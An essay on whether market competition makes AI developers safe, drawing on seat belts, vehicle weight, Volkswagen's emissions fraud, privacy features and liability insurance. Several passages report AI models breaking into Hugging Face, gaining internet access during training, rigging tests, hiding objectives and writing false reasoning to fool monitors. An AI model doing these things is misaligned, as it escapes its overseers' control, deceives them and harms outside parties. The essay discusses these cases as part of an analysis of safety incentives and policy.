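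A better test came in 1975, when Sweden made seat belts compulsory in front seats, because a law changes the behavior of careless people as well as careful ones. In Volvo's accident records, belt use rose from about half to more than 90%, and the share of drivers with serious or fatal injuries fell from 2.34% to 1.29%, though these percentages represent fewer than a hundred injured drivers.

Bohlin believed his 1967 report played a decisive part in the American government keeping a rule on shoulder belts and in Australia requiring people to wear belts. He was not a neutral source, but Lemelson-MIT also credits the report with influencing the American rule. According to *FMVSS Interpretation* (Nield, 1967), a letter from the US road-safety agency, the rule required an ordinary sedan built after January 1, 1968 to have six lap belts, and also upper-body belts in the outer front seats if people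 there could hit their heads on the frame above the windshield. The rule did not specify Bohlin's design, so many manufacturers installed separate lap and shoulder belts, according to the motoring club AAA Northeast.

Governments then had to make people use the belts. Britain required three-point belts in the front of new cars in 1967 but did not make drivers wear them until 1983. Several earlier bills had failed, one of them by 55 votes to 53 in the House of Lords. Germany made wearing belts compulsory in 1976, but about 40% of people ignored the law until the government introduced a fine of 40 marks in 1984. Belt use then rose to over 90%. New York passed the first American state law requiring people to wear belts in 1984, 25 years after Volvo's first cars with three-point belts.

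Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* gives the official American estimate that seat belts of all types saved 329,715 lives between 1960 and 2012. This includes lap belts, so Volvo deserves only part of the credit. Volvo's own estimate is more than a million lives saved worldwide.

Kahane's yearly totals, which include air bags and other improvements, show how much the law mattered. About 1,800 of the 613,501 lives saved, or 0.3%, were saved in the eight years before the federal standards. Some of that slow start was unavoidable because new equipment takes years to reach most cars on the road. But the steepest rise came when states began to require drivers to wear belts, which most of them already had in their cars. The number of lives saved each year rose from 4,835 in 1984 to more than 11,000 in 1988.

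### How Volvo's lead shrank

A legal minimum gives carmakers no reason to exceed it, but published crash ratings do. When Euro NCAP began testing in 1997, manufacturers complained that no car could earn four stars for protecting adults. The Volvo S40 did so within months. In 2001 the Renault Laguna became the first car to earn five stars, a rating that later became common. Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA* credits both regulation and consumer information for the improvement in American cars. Global NCAP promotes crash ratings, so it could be expected to say this, but regulation and ratings do work well together.

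As ordinary cars become safer, buyers also gain less from choosing a safer brand. Kahane estimates that the average vehicle on American roads in 2012 was 56% less deadly for its occupants than one from the late 1950s. If an ordinary car once carried a one in 1,000 chance of a death over its lifetime and a Volvo halved it, the reduction would be worth $1,500 to buyers, who seem to value a life at $3 million. After a 56% fall in the ordinary car's risk, halving what remains would be worth $660. Volvo still has very low death rates, but it now has to spend more on engineering to earn a smaller premium.

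### When copying pays

A rival interested only in money copies a safety practice when the profit it would otherwise lose exceeds the cost of the practice. Suppose a practice costs $10 million a year, and the only company that offers it takes $30 million a year in profit from its rival, for a net gain of $20 million. The rival can win back its $30 million a year by spending $10 million, so it copies the practice. Both companies then pay for the practice and neither gains customers from it, but neither can stop without losing some. If the rival takes three years to catch up, the leader has made $60 million by then, and the cost of continuing the practice uses up that gain over the next six years.

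If the practice costs $100 million a year, the rival would rather lose the $30 million than adopt it, and a leader that cared only about profit would never have started it. If buyers can't see the practice, even $10 million is too much to pay. A law requiring such practices can make them affordable, because a company no longer loses sales to rivals that skip them.

### What Google copied from Apple

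Google's parent company gets about three-quarters of its revenue from advertising, so copying some of Apple's privacy features would cost it more than copying others. In 2021 Android phones began to show when an app was using the microphone or camera, a year after iPhones did. In 2022 Google's app store started listing what data each app collects, 16 months after Apple's. In November 2025 Google announced Private AI Compute, a system for handling AI requests that resembles Apple's Private Cloud Compute. None of these features does much to reduce Google's advertising revenue.

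Google has not copied Apple's tracking prompt, so Android apps don't have to ask before tracking users. Users can delete the advertising ID on their phones, but they have to find the setting themselves.

In January 2020, Google promised to remove third-party cookies from its Chrome browser within two years and replace them with methods that revealed less about each person. These cookies are small files that let an advertising company recognize the same browser on many websites. Apple's Safari browser had begun restricting them in 2017 and blocked them all by default in March 2020. Google postponed the change several times, tried it on 1% of users in January 2024, and gave up that July. In April 2025 it also dropped a plan to ask users whether they wanted the cookies, and in October it retired most of the replacement technology.

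Protecting its income seems to explain only part of Google's decision. Advertisements on other companies' websites, which depend most on these cookies, brought in under a tenth of its parent company's revenue in 2024. Britain's competition authority had investigated the plan because it feared Google would gain an advantage over its rivals. Other advertising firms would have lost the data they got from the cookies, while Google could still have tracked what people did on YouTube and in its search engine. Advertisers and publishers objected for similar reasons.

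The missing prompt on Android is clearer evidence, since no regulator had forbidden one. By comparison, Mozilla has no large advertising network to protect, and its Firefox browser was blocking known tracking cookies by default in 2019. Privacy features spread much more easily to companies that could afford them than to Google, which had the most to lose.

### Anthropic's race to the top

Anthropic wants its own conduct to change what other AI developers do. Amodei told Perrigo that he wanted an industry in which "everyone can be the good guy". He compared the industry to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which each side gains by betraying the other, but both end up worse off than if neither had. In AI, each company gains by taking risks whatever its rivals do. Amodei said he wanted to change the incentives until the dilemma disappeared.

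A careful developer that stays competitive might lead rivals and lawmakers to follow it. Customers may start asking other companies for the same protections, and researchers may prefer to work for the careful developer. Lawmakers can also see that a precaution is practical, which makes it harder for anyone else to call it impossible.

Anthropic's favorite example is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Other leading developers later published similar documents, usually called safety frameworks.

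| Developer | First safety framework | Months after Anthropic | What governments were doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | – | Britain was preparing an AI safety summit for November |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 | The summit had just taken place |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 | A second summit, in Seoul, was days away |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 | A deadline agreed in Seoul was a week away |

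Dubach warns that these similarities don't prove Anthropic caused the others to act, because all of them faced similar pressure from regulators. The dates support his caution, especially for Meta. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and Meta, Amazon and Microsoft all did so that month. Government pressure may have hurried Anthropic too, since Britain had asked developers for their safety policies before the 2023 summit. The idea was also not Anthropic's alone, as the evaluators now called METR helped develop it.

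OpenAI is the most likely case of direct imitation, because it published its framework within three months of Anthropic's, before anyone had set a deadline. Anthropic probably influenced the later companies indirectly. Governments asked for frameworks partly because one already existed. Bohlin's accident study similarly influenced other carmakers through lawmakers.

Dubach suggests comparing how fast safety practices and new capabilities spread. By that measure, safety practices are spreading more slowly. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Meta took more than four times as long to publish a safety framework, which costs far less to produce than a new model.

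### Loosening together

Companies can also follow each other in weakening safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that relaxing them would not make severe harm meaningfully more likely, and to announce any change. In February 2025 Google DeepMind described some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good if only one company adopted them.

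In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with a policy that separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Google DeepMind already had a similar arrangement, so the company that was supposed to lead ended up close to a rival's position. Anthropic may not have copied Google DeepMind, because the reasoning is sound enough for two companies to reach separately. But if each developer ties its precautions to what the others do, a company that weakens its precautions gives the rest a reason to do the same.

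Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, had warned of this in 2024. He told Perrigo that the voluntary policies were "a process that could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive", and that governments should set the thresholds.

### OpenAI's pauses

Some of the most expensive precautions of 2026 came from OpenAI, which advertises its caution much less than Anthropic does. After its models hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August, Kahn reported. The company tightened its test environments and began monitoring its models' written reasoning more closely. It said the new controls were also a response to Astra, an unreleased model that posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under OpenAI's own framework.

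*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes another pause. From September 20 to October 1, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It has since cut off live internet access during frontier training. It also now requires a review before a model passes from researchers to other staff, and another before release.

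OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British law has required them from offshore oil operators since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Those operators have to convince a government regulator, while OpenAI decides for itself whether its argument is good enough.

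These steps fit poorly with a simple story in which Anthropic leads and others follow. OpenAI's pauses came months before Anthropic announced its own training delay, and they were prompted by an accident, not a competitor's example. But the steps also give some support to the idea of a race to the top. The framework that classed Astra as a critical risk descends from one OpenAI published in 2023, three months after Anthropic published its own. That framework was easy to adopt, but it came to matter once OpenAI had a model dangerous enough to reach its highest category. OpenAI also let outside evaluators work inside the company about a month after Anthropic did, although negotiations with four organizations had probably begun earlier.

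### Why pressure to improve is not enough

Competition fixes some problems quickly. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users so heavily that they complained, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. No law required this, but users could see the fault and had other chatbots to choose from.

Competition can make companies safer without making every company safe enough. If five developers each had a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be close to 5%. If competition led four of them to cut their risk to 0.1% while the fifth changed nothing, the total would fall to about 1.4%. That would be a big improvement, but the fifth developer would then account for roughly 70% of the remaining risk, and further progress by the other four would hardly help.

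Anthropic does not claim that competition alone is enough. Amodei told Perrigo he hoped the company's policy would eventually lead to binding regulation. But the phrase "race to the top" does not mention regulation, and people who hear it may conclude that the market will ensure safety.

### What the law now requires

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, equal to about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its July rate.

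New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an office to oversee developers. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the bill, and these removed the ban, which was the provision most likely to cost developers money.

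The European Union goes further. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful models to test them, secure them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. Most leading Western developers have signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under the code, developers should not go ahead with a model whose risks are unacceptable, but they largely set their own criteria for which risks are acceptable.

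Much of this writes leading developers' existing practices into law, which is a success for the race to the top. But while the American rule of 1968 required carmakers to install seat belts, California and New York mainly require AI companies to describe their precautions and follow them as described. A company may also revise its framework if it explains why, so California's law did not stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

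The experience of all three industries suggests that competition will spread cheap, visible precautions, but that expensive ones will need a law. AI developers will probably keep copying each other's published frameworks, test results and arrangements with evaluators. They are less likely to copy anything that keeps a finished model off the market for months. The pauses of 2026 are a partial exception, since no law required them, but OpenAI's were short and followed accidents, and Anthropic's lasts six weeks and comes while the company leads the market. The prediction would look wrong if Google or Meta, without an accident or a legal order, held back a model for several months because Anthropic had done so.

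## Where the analogy fails: harm to people who are not customers

A seat belt protects the person wearing it, so Volvo could sell it to that person. An iPhone's privacy settings mostly protect its owner, though they also help the friends whose messages are on the phone. A safeguard against an AI catastrophe protects everyone, including people who use a competitor's model or have never used AI, so a customer who pays extra for a careful company's model gets no more protection from a catastrophe than a neighbor who doesn't.

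The standard example of an externality, an effect on people outside a sale, is a factory that dumps waste in a river. Dumping saves money for the factory and perhaps its customers, but people downstream get dirty water. The factory has too little reason to stop, even if cleaning the waste would cost much less than the damage.

### A $2 billion safeguard

Suppose a safeguard would cost an AI developer $2 billion and cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 0.3% to 0.2%. Multiplying the loss by the 0.1-percentage-point reduction gives an expected benefit to society of $10 billion, five times the safeguard's cost.

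If the developer is worth $1 trillion, its shareholders can lose at most that much, because the law does not make them pay the company's debts out of their other property. The safeguard is therefore worth at most $1 billion to them, half of what it costs.

| Who is counting (illustrative) | Most they could lose | Expected gain from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the world together | $10 trillion | $10 billion |
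| Company worth $2 trillion | $2 trillion | $2 billion |
| Company worth $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 billion |
| One person, on average | $1,250 | $1.25 |

Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on November 19, its first day of trading, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. A company of that size would just break even on this safeguard, but it would have no financial reason to buy one that cost $3 billion. In general, let *q* be the amount by which a safeguard lowers the probability of a disaster, *H* the harm the disaster would do, and *V* the company's value. Society gains if the safeguard costs less than *qH*, but the company gains only if it costs less than *qV*. Even *qV* overstates the company's incentive, since it assumes that investigators would trace the disaster to the company's model and that its shares would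 then be worth nothing.

Charging customers for the safeguard would not help much. If 10 million subscribers shared the cost, each would pay $200 for protection worth about $1.25 to them, and any one of them could cancel and still be protected.

The example leaves out some private reasons to be careful. Executives and shareholders live in the same world as everyone else, and one who thinks AI might kill her children would spend more than *qV* on the safeguard. Pension funds own shares in almost every large company, so a $10 trillion disaster would cost them far more than their stake in one AI developer. They ought to want the safeguard, but a fund with a small stake does not decide what Anthropic builds.

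### What a heavier car does to other people

Cars have a milder version of this problem. When two cars collide, extra weight protects the people in the heavier one and endangers the people in the lighter one. *Pounds that Kill* (Anderson and Auffhammer, 2011) estimated how the chance of a death in one car changed with the weight of the other, controlling for the first car's own weight, the drivers' ages, seat belt use, the weather and the city. The data came from police records in eight American states and covered 4.8 million vehicles in two-vehicle crashes, with each vehicle's weight looked up from its identification number.

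Being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raised the chance of a death in the struck car by 0.11 percentage points, or 47% of the average risk. If the striking vehicle was an SUV, pickup or minivan, the risk rose by a further 40% of the average, though some of that may come from the way people drive them. When two vehicles of equal weight collided, heavier pairs were no deadlier than lighter ones, which suggests that weight itself causes the additional deaths, rather than drivers of heavy cars having worse crashes for other reasons.

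In the final version of the study, Anderson and Auffhammer (2014) put the cost to other people at $136 billion a year, equivalent to a tax of 97 cents a gallon on gasoline. They also describe car buying as an arms race in which people buy heavier cars partly to protect themselves from other heavy cars, which makes cars more expensive without preventing many deaths. They argue that lawsuits do little to discourage this, because drivers have to pay only if they were negligent, and most could not afford to anyway. The US government valued a life at $5.8 million, but 44 states required drivers to carry insurance of $25,000 or less for each injured person.

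Volvo has taken part in this arms race. The 240 station wagon that survived the monster truck weighed about 3,000 pounds, and a current XC90 weighs more than 4,500. By Anderson and Auffhammer's estimate, the extra weight alone would increase the danger to people in a car it hit by about 70% of the average danger. But drivers of other vehicles die in crashes with the XC90 at less than half the usual rate, probably because of its automatic braking and cautious owners.

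Volvo's safety features mainly protect its buyers, but its work on pedestrian safety is a partial exception. In 2010 it introduced a system on the S60 that detected people in front of the car and braked automatically. In 2012 it gave the V40 hatchback an external airbag that inflated over the base of the windshield to cushion a pedestrian's head. Pedestrians don't pay Volvo for these features, but the work also helped sell cars, because drivers badly want to avoid hitting a child and Euro NCAP has counted pedestrian protection in its overall star rating since 2009. Automatic braking became common throughout the industry. Volvo left the external airbag, which doesn't protect the people who buy the car, out of the new XC90 in 2014.

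### Volkswagen's clean diesels

Volkswagen is a closer analogy for a careless AI developer than Volvo is for a careful one, because Volkswagen's diesel fraud mainly harmed people who were not its customers. The company had advertised "clean diesel" in the United States, which was a claim about harm to other people. The cars had software designed to cheat official emissions tests, and outside those tests some of them emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The economists Diane Alexander and Hannes Schwandt later found that American counties with more of these cars had more underweight babies and more asthma attacks among children.

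Buyers of Volkswagen's diesel cars could not see or smell the extra pollution, and cheating on emissions tests helped the company give them good mileage and performance at a reasonable price. An AI developer could do something similar by quietly weakening its safeguards against biological weapons. Ordinary customers would notice only that the model refused fewer harmless requests, and might well prefer it.

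In the main American settlement, in 2016, Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $10 billion on its customers, who could sell their cars back at the pre-scandal price and collect at least $5,100 more. It put $2.7 billion into projects to reduce pollution but paid nothing directly to people who had breathed the fumes. Unlike an owner with a sales contract and a car, the parents of a child with asthma had no way to show which car's exhaust was responsible.

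### Why Anthropic says it has to be at the front

Volvo could make a safe car without making the fastest one, and in 2020 it limited its cars' top speed. Anthropic, by contrast, argues that its safety work requires models about as capable as anyone else's. Some dangerous behavior, such as hiding reasoning from monitors, appears mainly in very capable models, so studying it requires access to them. Anthropic also expects governments and other developers to listen more to a company with a leading model. Both arguments rest on the assumption that somebody will build very powerful AI anyway, in which case it is better for careful people to be among the first.

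If the assumption is right, staying out would accomplish little. But even a careful developer adds some risk. Suppose four developers each have a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and a fifth joins with a 0.2% chance. The total yearly risk rises from about 3.9% to 4.1%. Joining makes the world safer only if it lowers the other four companies' risk by more than about 0.05 percentage points each. The fifth developer might achieve that by persuading them to adopt one good safeguard, but it could also raise their risk by frightening them into skipping a month of testing. Nobody can measure either effect well enough to settle the argument.

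Anthropic's finances make its safety argument for staying at the frontier harder to judge from outside. Mowshowitz reads the core business plan in the company's prospectus as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and notes its claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. He puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. Anthropic will need years of growth to pay those bills, so it would now have to stay at the frontier even if the safety argument were wrong. Volvo's engineers could improve a car door without also having to build the hazard they were protecting people from.

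Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in June, Anthropic suggested the world might benefit from slower AI development if its peers worldwide agreed and somebody could enforce the agreement. The company had filed confidentially to sell shares days earlier, and critics had long accused it of "doom marketing". The suggestion is still consistent with the theory of externalities, since a factory owner who would like every factory to stop polluting may be unwilling to stop first.

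### Learning from crashes

Dario Amodei himself told Congress that AI models would soon be like cars or airplanes, which are very useful but can kill people if designed badly, and asked for safety tests before release. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, a book that argues against building superintelligence, calls the comparison disingenuous. It argues that Amodei puts the chance of a civilization-level catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and nobody would board an airplane with those odds. That is a fair point about scale, but Amodei used the comparison to argue for compulsory testing, which was more than the industry had at the time.

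The analogy fails more seriously in how engineers learn. American police record about six million crashes a year, and about 40,000 people die in them. Volvo's researchers could study 28,000 accidents for a single report, and the company survived even the worst crashes and could improve the car afterward.

Anderson and Auffhammer could detect a difference of 0.11 percentage points in the risk of death because their main analysis used about 2.8 million vehicle records. The safeguard in the worked example would reduce risk by almost as much, but nobody will ever have millions of records of AI catastrophes. Even if the figures in the example were yearly risks, the safeguard would only reduce the rate of disasters from one every 333 years to one every 500. Its inventors would have to argue for it from theory and smaller accidents, and a finance chief who did not want to spend the $2 billion could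 always find a reason to doubt their argument.

Companies can learn from accidents that kill no one. After models broke into real systems in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted internet access during their tests. Airlines have learned a great deal from near misses in the same way. But AI models, unlike airplanes, could become smarter than the people investigating them. One AI researcher told Axios that models smarter than people would succeed in tricking them, and that many current safety methods would then stop working.

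### Models that nobody buys

That researcher was one of more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. People inside and outside the companies were also debating whether to keep the most advanced models for internal use only.

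Unlike a car that never leaves the factory, an AI model can harm outsiders before anyone sells it. Mills notes that unreleased models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Most of the ways customers might encourage safety depend on a sale. If a model is only for internal use, no bank compares it with a competitor's, and nobody can cancel a subscription to it. Employees can still object, and several told Axios that their executives had lost touch with how serious the dangers were. Employees can also resign or talk to reporters, but both are clumsy ways to get a safeguard built. California's law helps a little by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

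A company also gives up less than it used to by keeping a model internal. When Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022, it had almost nothing else to sell. In 2026 one of its mathematicians used an unreleased Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and a model that can do this can also speed up the company's own research. Some people Mills spoke to would like the companies to keep their best models internal and sell business and scientific products built on them. That may be safer than a full release, but it would be weak evidence that the companies were sacrificing their own interests.

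Anthropic has a selfish reason to keep its internal models well behaved, since it is their main user and has more at stake than any outside customer. According to Nolan, Anthropic's prospectus warned that these models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could weaken that work or introduce flaws into the training of later models. But Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at concealing their objectives and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline, so it may fail to notice a problem it has good reason to prevent.

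### Too big to insure

Insurance can turn harm to strangers into a cost for the company that causes it. Because insurers expect to pay for accidents, they charge careless customers more, and American car insurers also fund crash tests. If an insurer had to cover the full $10 trillion in the worked example, it could cut the developer's premium by $10 billion for installing the safeguard, and the developer would then spend the $2 billion to install it.

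No insurer could make that promise. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and perhaps of the whole insurance industry. Anthropic also said that its current policies may not be sufficient (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Hurricane Katrina, the costliest disaster ever for insurers, cost them about $100 billion in today's money, one-hundredth of the loss in the example. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion has no financial reason to care whether the harm is $1 billion or $10 trillion.

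Insurance has already fallen short on an ordinary claim. Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not fully cover Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. Companies make such promises to people they have contracts with, so a stranger who falls ill in an engineered epidemic would not be covered by one.

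Anthropic's prospectus includes a warning that the company's public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti pointed out. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harm its products could do to everyone else. He helped compile a register of 103 AI risks that could serve as a starting point. Outsiders would learn more about their risks from such a statement, but it would not give them any way to collect damages.

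The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a stronger remedy. When a company causes a small accident that could easily have been a disaster, he would let courts add punitive damages for the larger risk it took. The company would then pay while it still had money. This could work well for AI failures that are preceded by smaller accidents, but it would do nothing about a catastrophe that came without one.

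### Reliability, reputation and research

People who think the market will handle catastrophic risk can answer much of this. Their best argument is that alignment research, which protects everybody, overlaps with the work on dependable models that customers already pay for. In the worked example, the safeguard costs the developer $1 billion more than the developer gains from it. If the same work also improved the product, and customers paid an extra $1 billion for the improvement, that would cover the difference.

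What customers want and what protects other people seem likely to overlap a lot for some problems. Training can teach models to cheat on the tests that reward them, and a programmer whose coding assistant rigs a test will complain if she notices. But she may not be able to tell a fix that stops the cheating from one that teaches the model to hide it better, and researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes wrote false reasoning to satisfy their monitors. The overlap is much smaller for misuse, because a model that reliably follows instructions is also useful to a terrorist. So customers will pay for some alignment research, but probably not for the research that matters most in a catastrophe.

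A public disaster would destroy the company's brand, which gives the company a strong reason to prevent one. But the worked example already includes this incentive, because the brand is part of the $1 trillion the company could lose.

Reputation gives developers a much stronger incentive to prevent smaller disasters. If an accident did $50 billion of damage and cut the developer's value by $300 billion, the developer would lose six times as much as the victims. An accident at one company can also hurt the others. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, partly because a second accident anywhere could have put them all out of business. AI developers may come to see their position similarly.

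But companies survive scandals more often than this reply assumes. If Anyone Builds It points out that Volkswagen is still a giant, and so is Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Volkswagen's fraud cost it more than €30 billion, yet in 2016, the year after the scandal broke, it sold more vehicles than any other carmaker. Boeing did suffer, delivering fewer airplanes than Airbus every year from 2019 to 2025, but its victims included airline passengers, while most of Volkswagen's victims never bought anything from it. An AI developer whose model hurt strangers might keep its customers, as Volkswagen did, unless governments stepped in.

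The last reply is that commercial success gives a careful company money for research and influence over others. Anthropic could afford the $2 billion safeguard, and the law allows it to buy one. Anthropic says on the cover of its prospectus that, as a public benefit corporation, it has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct materially affects. Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so the people affected must rely on the founders to take it seriously, which they have the votes to do. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", but Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic also warned investors that extra safety testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes'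 *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

Research may close more of the gap than generosity does, because it can make safeguards cheaper for everyone. Suppose Anthropic spent heavily to find a way to provide the same protection for $500 million instead of $2 billion, and published the method. Any developer worth $1 trillion could then gain up to $1 billion by spending $500 million, so it would have a financial reason to adopt the method even if its managers didn't care about strangers. Anthropic's sales would have paid for research that protects people who never bought Claude. But a developer worth $50 billion would gain only up to $50 million, far less than the method's cost, and its models might be just as dangerous.
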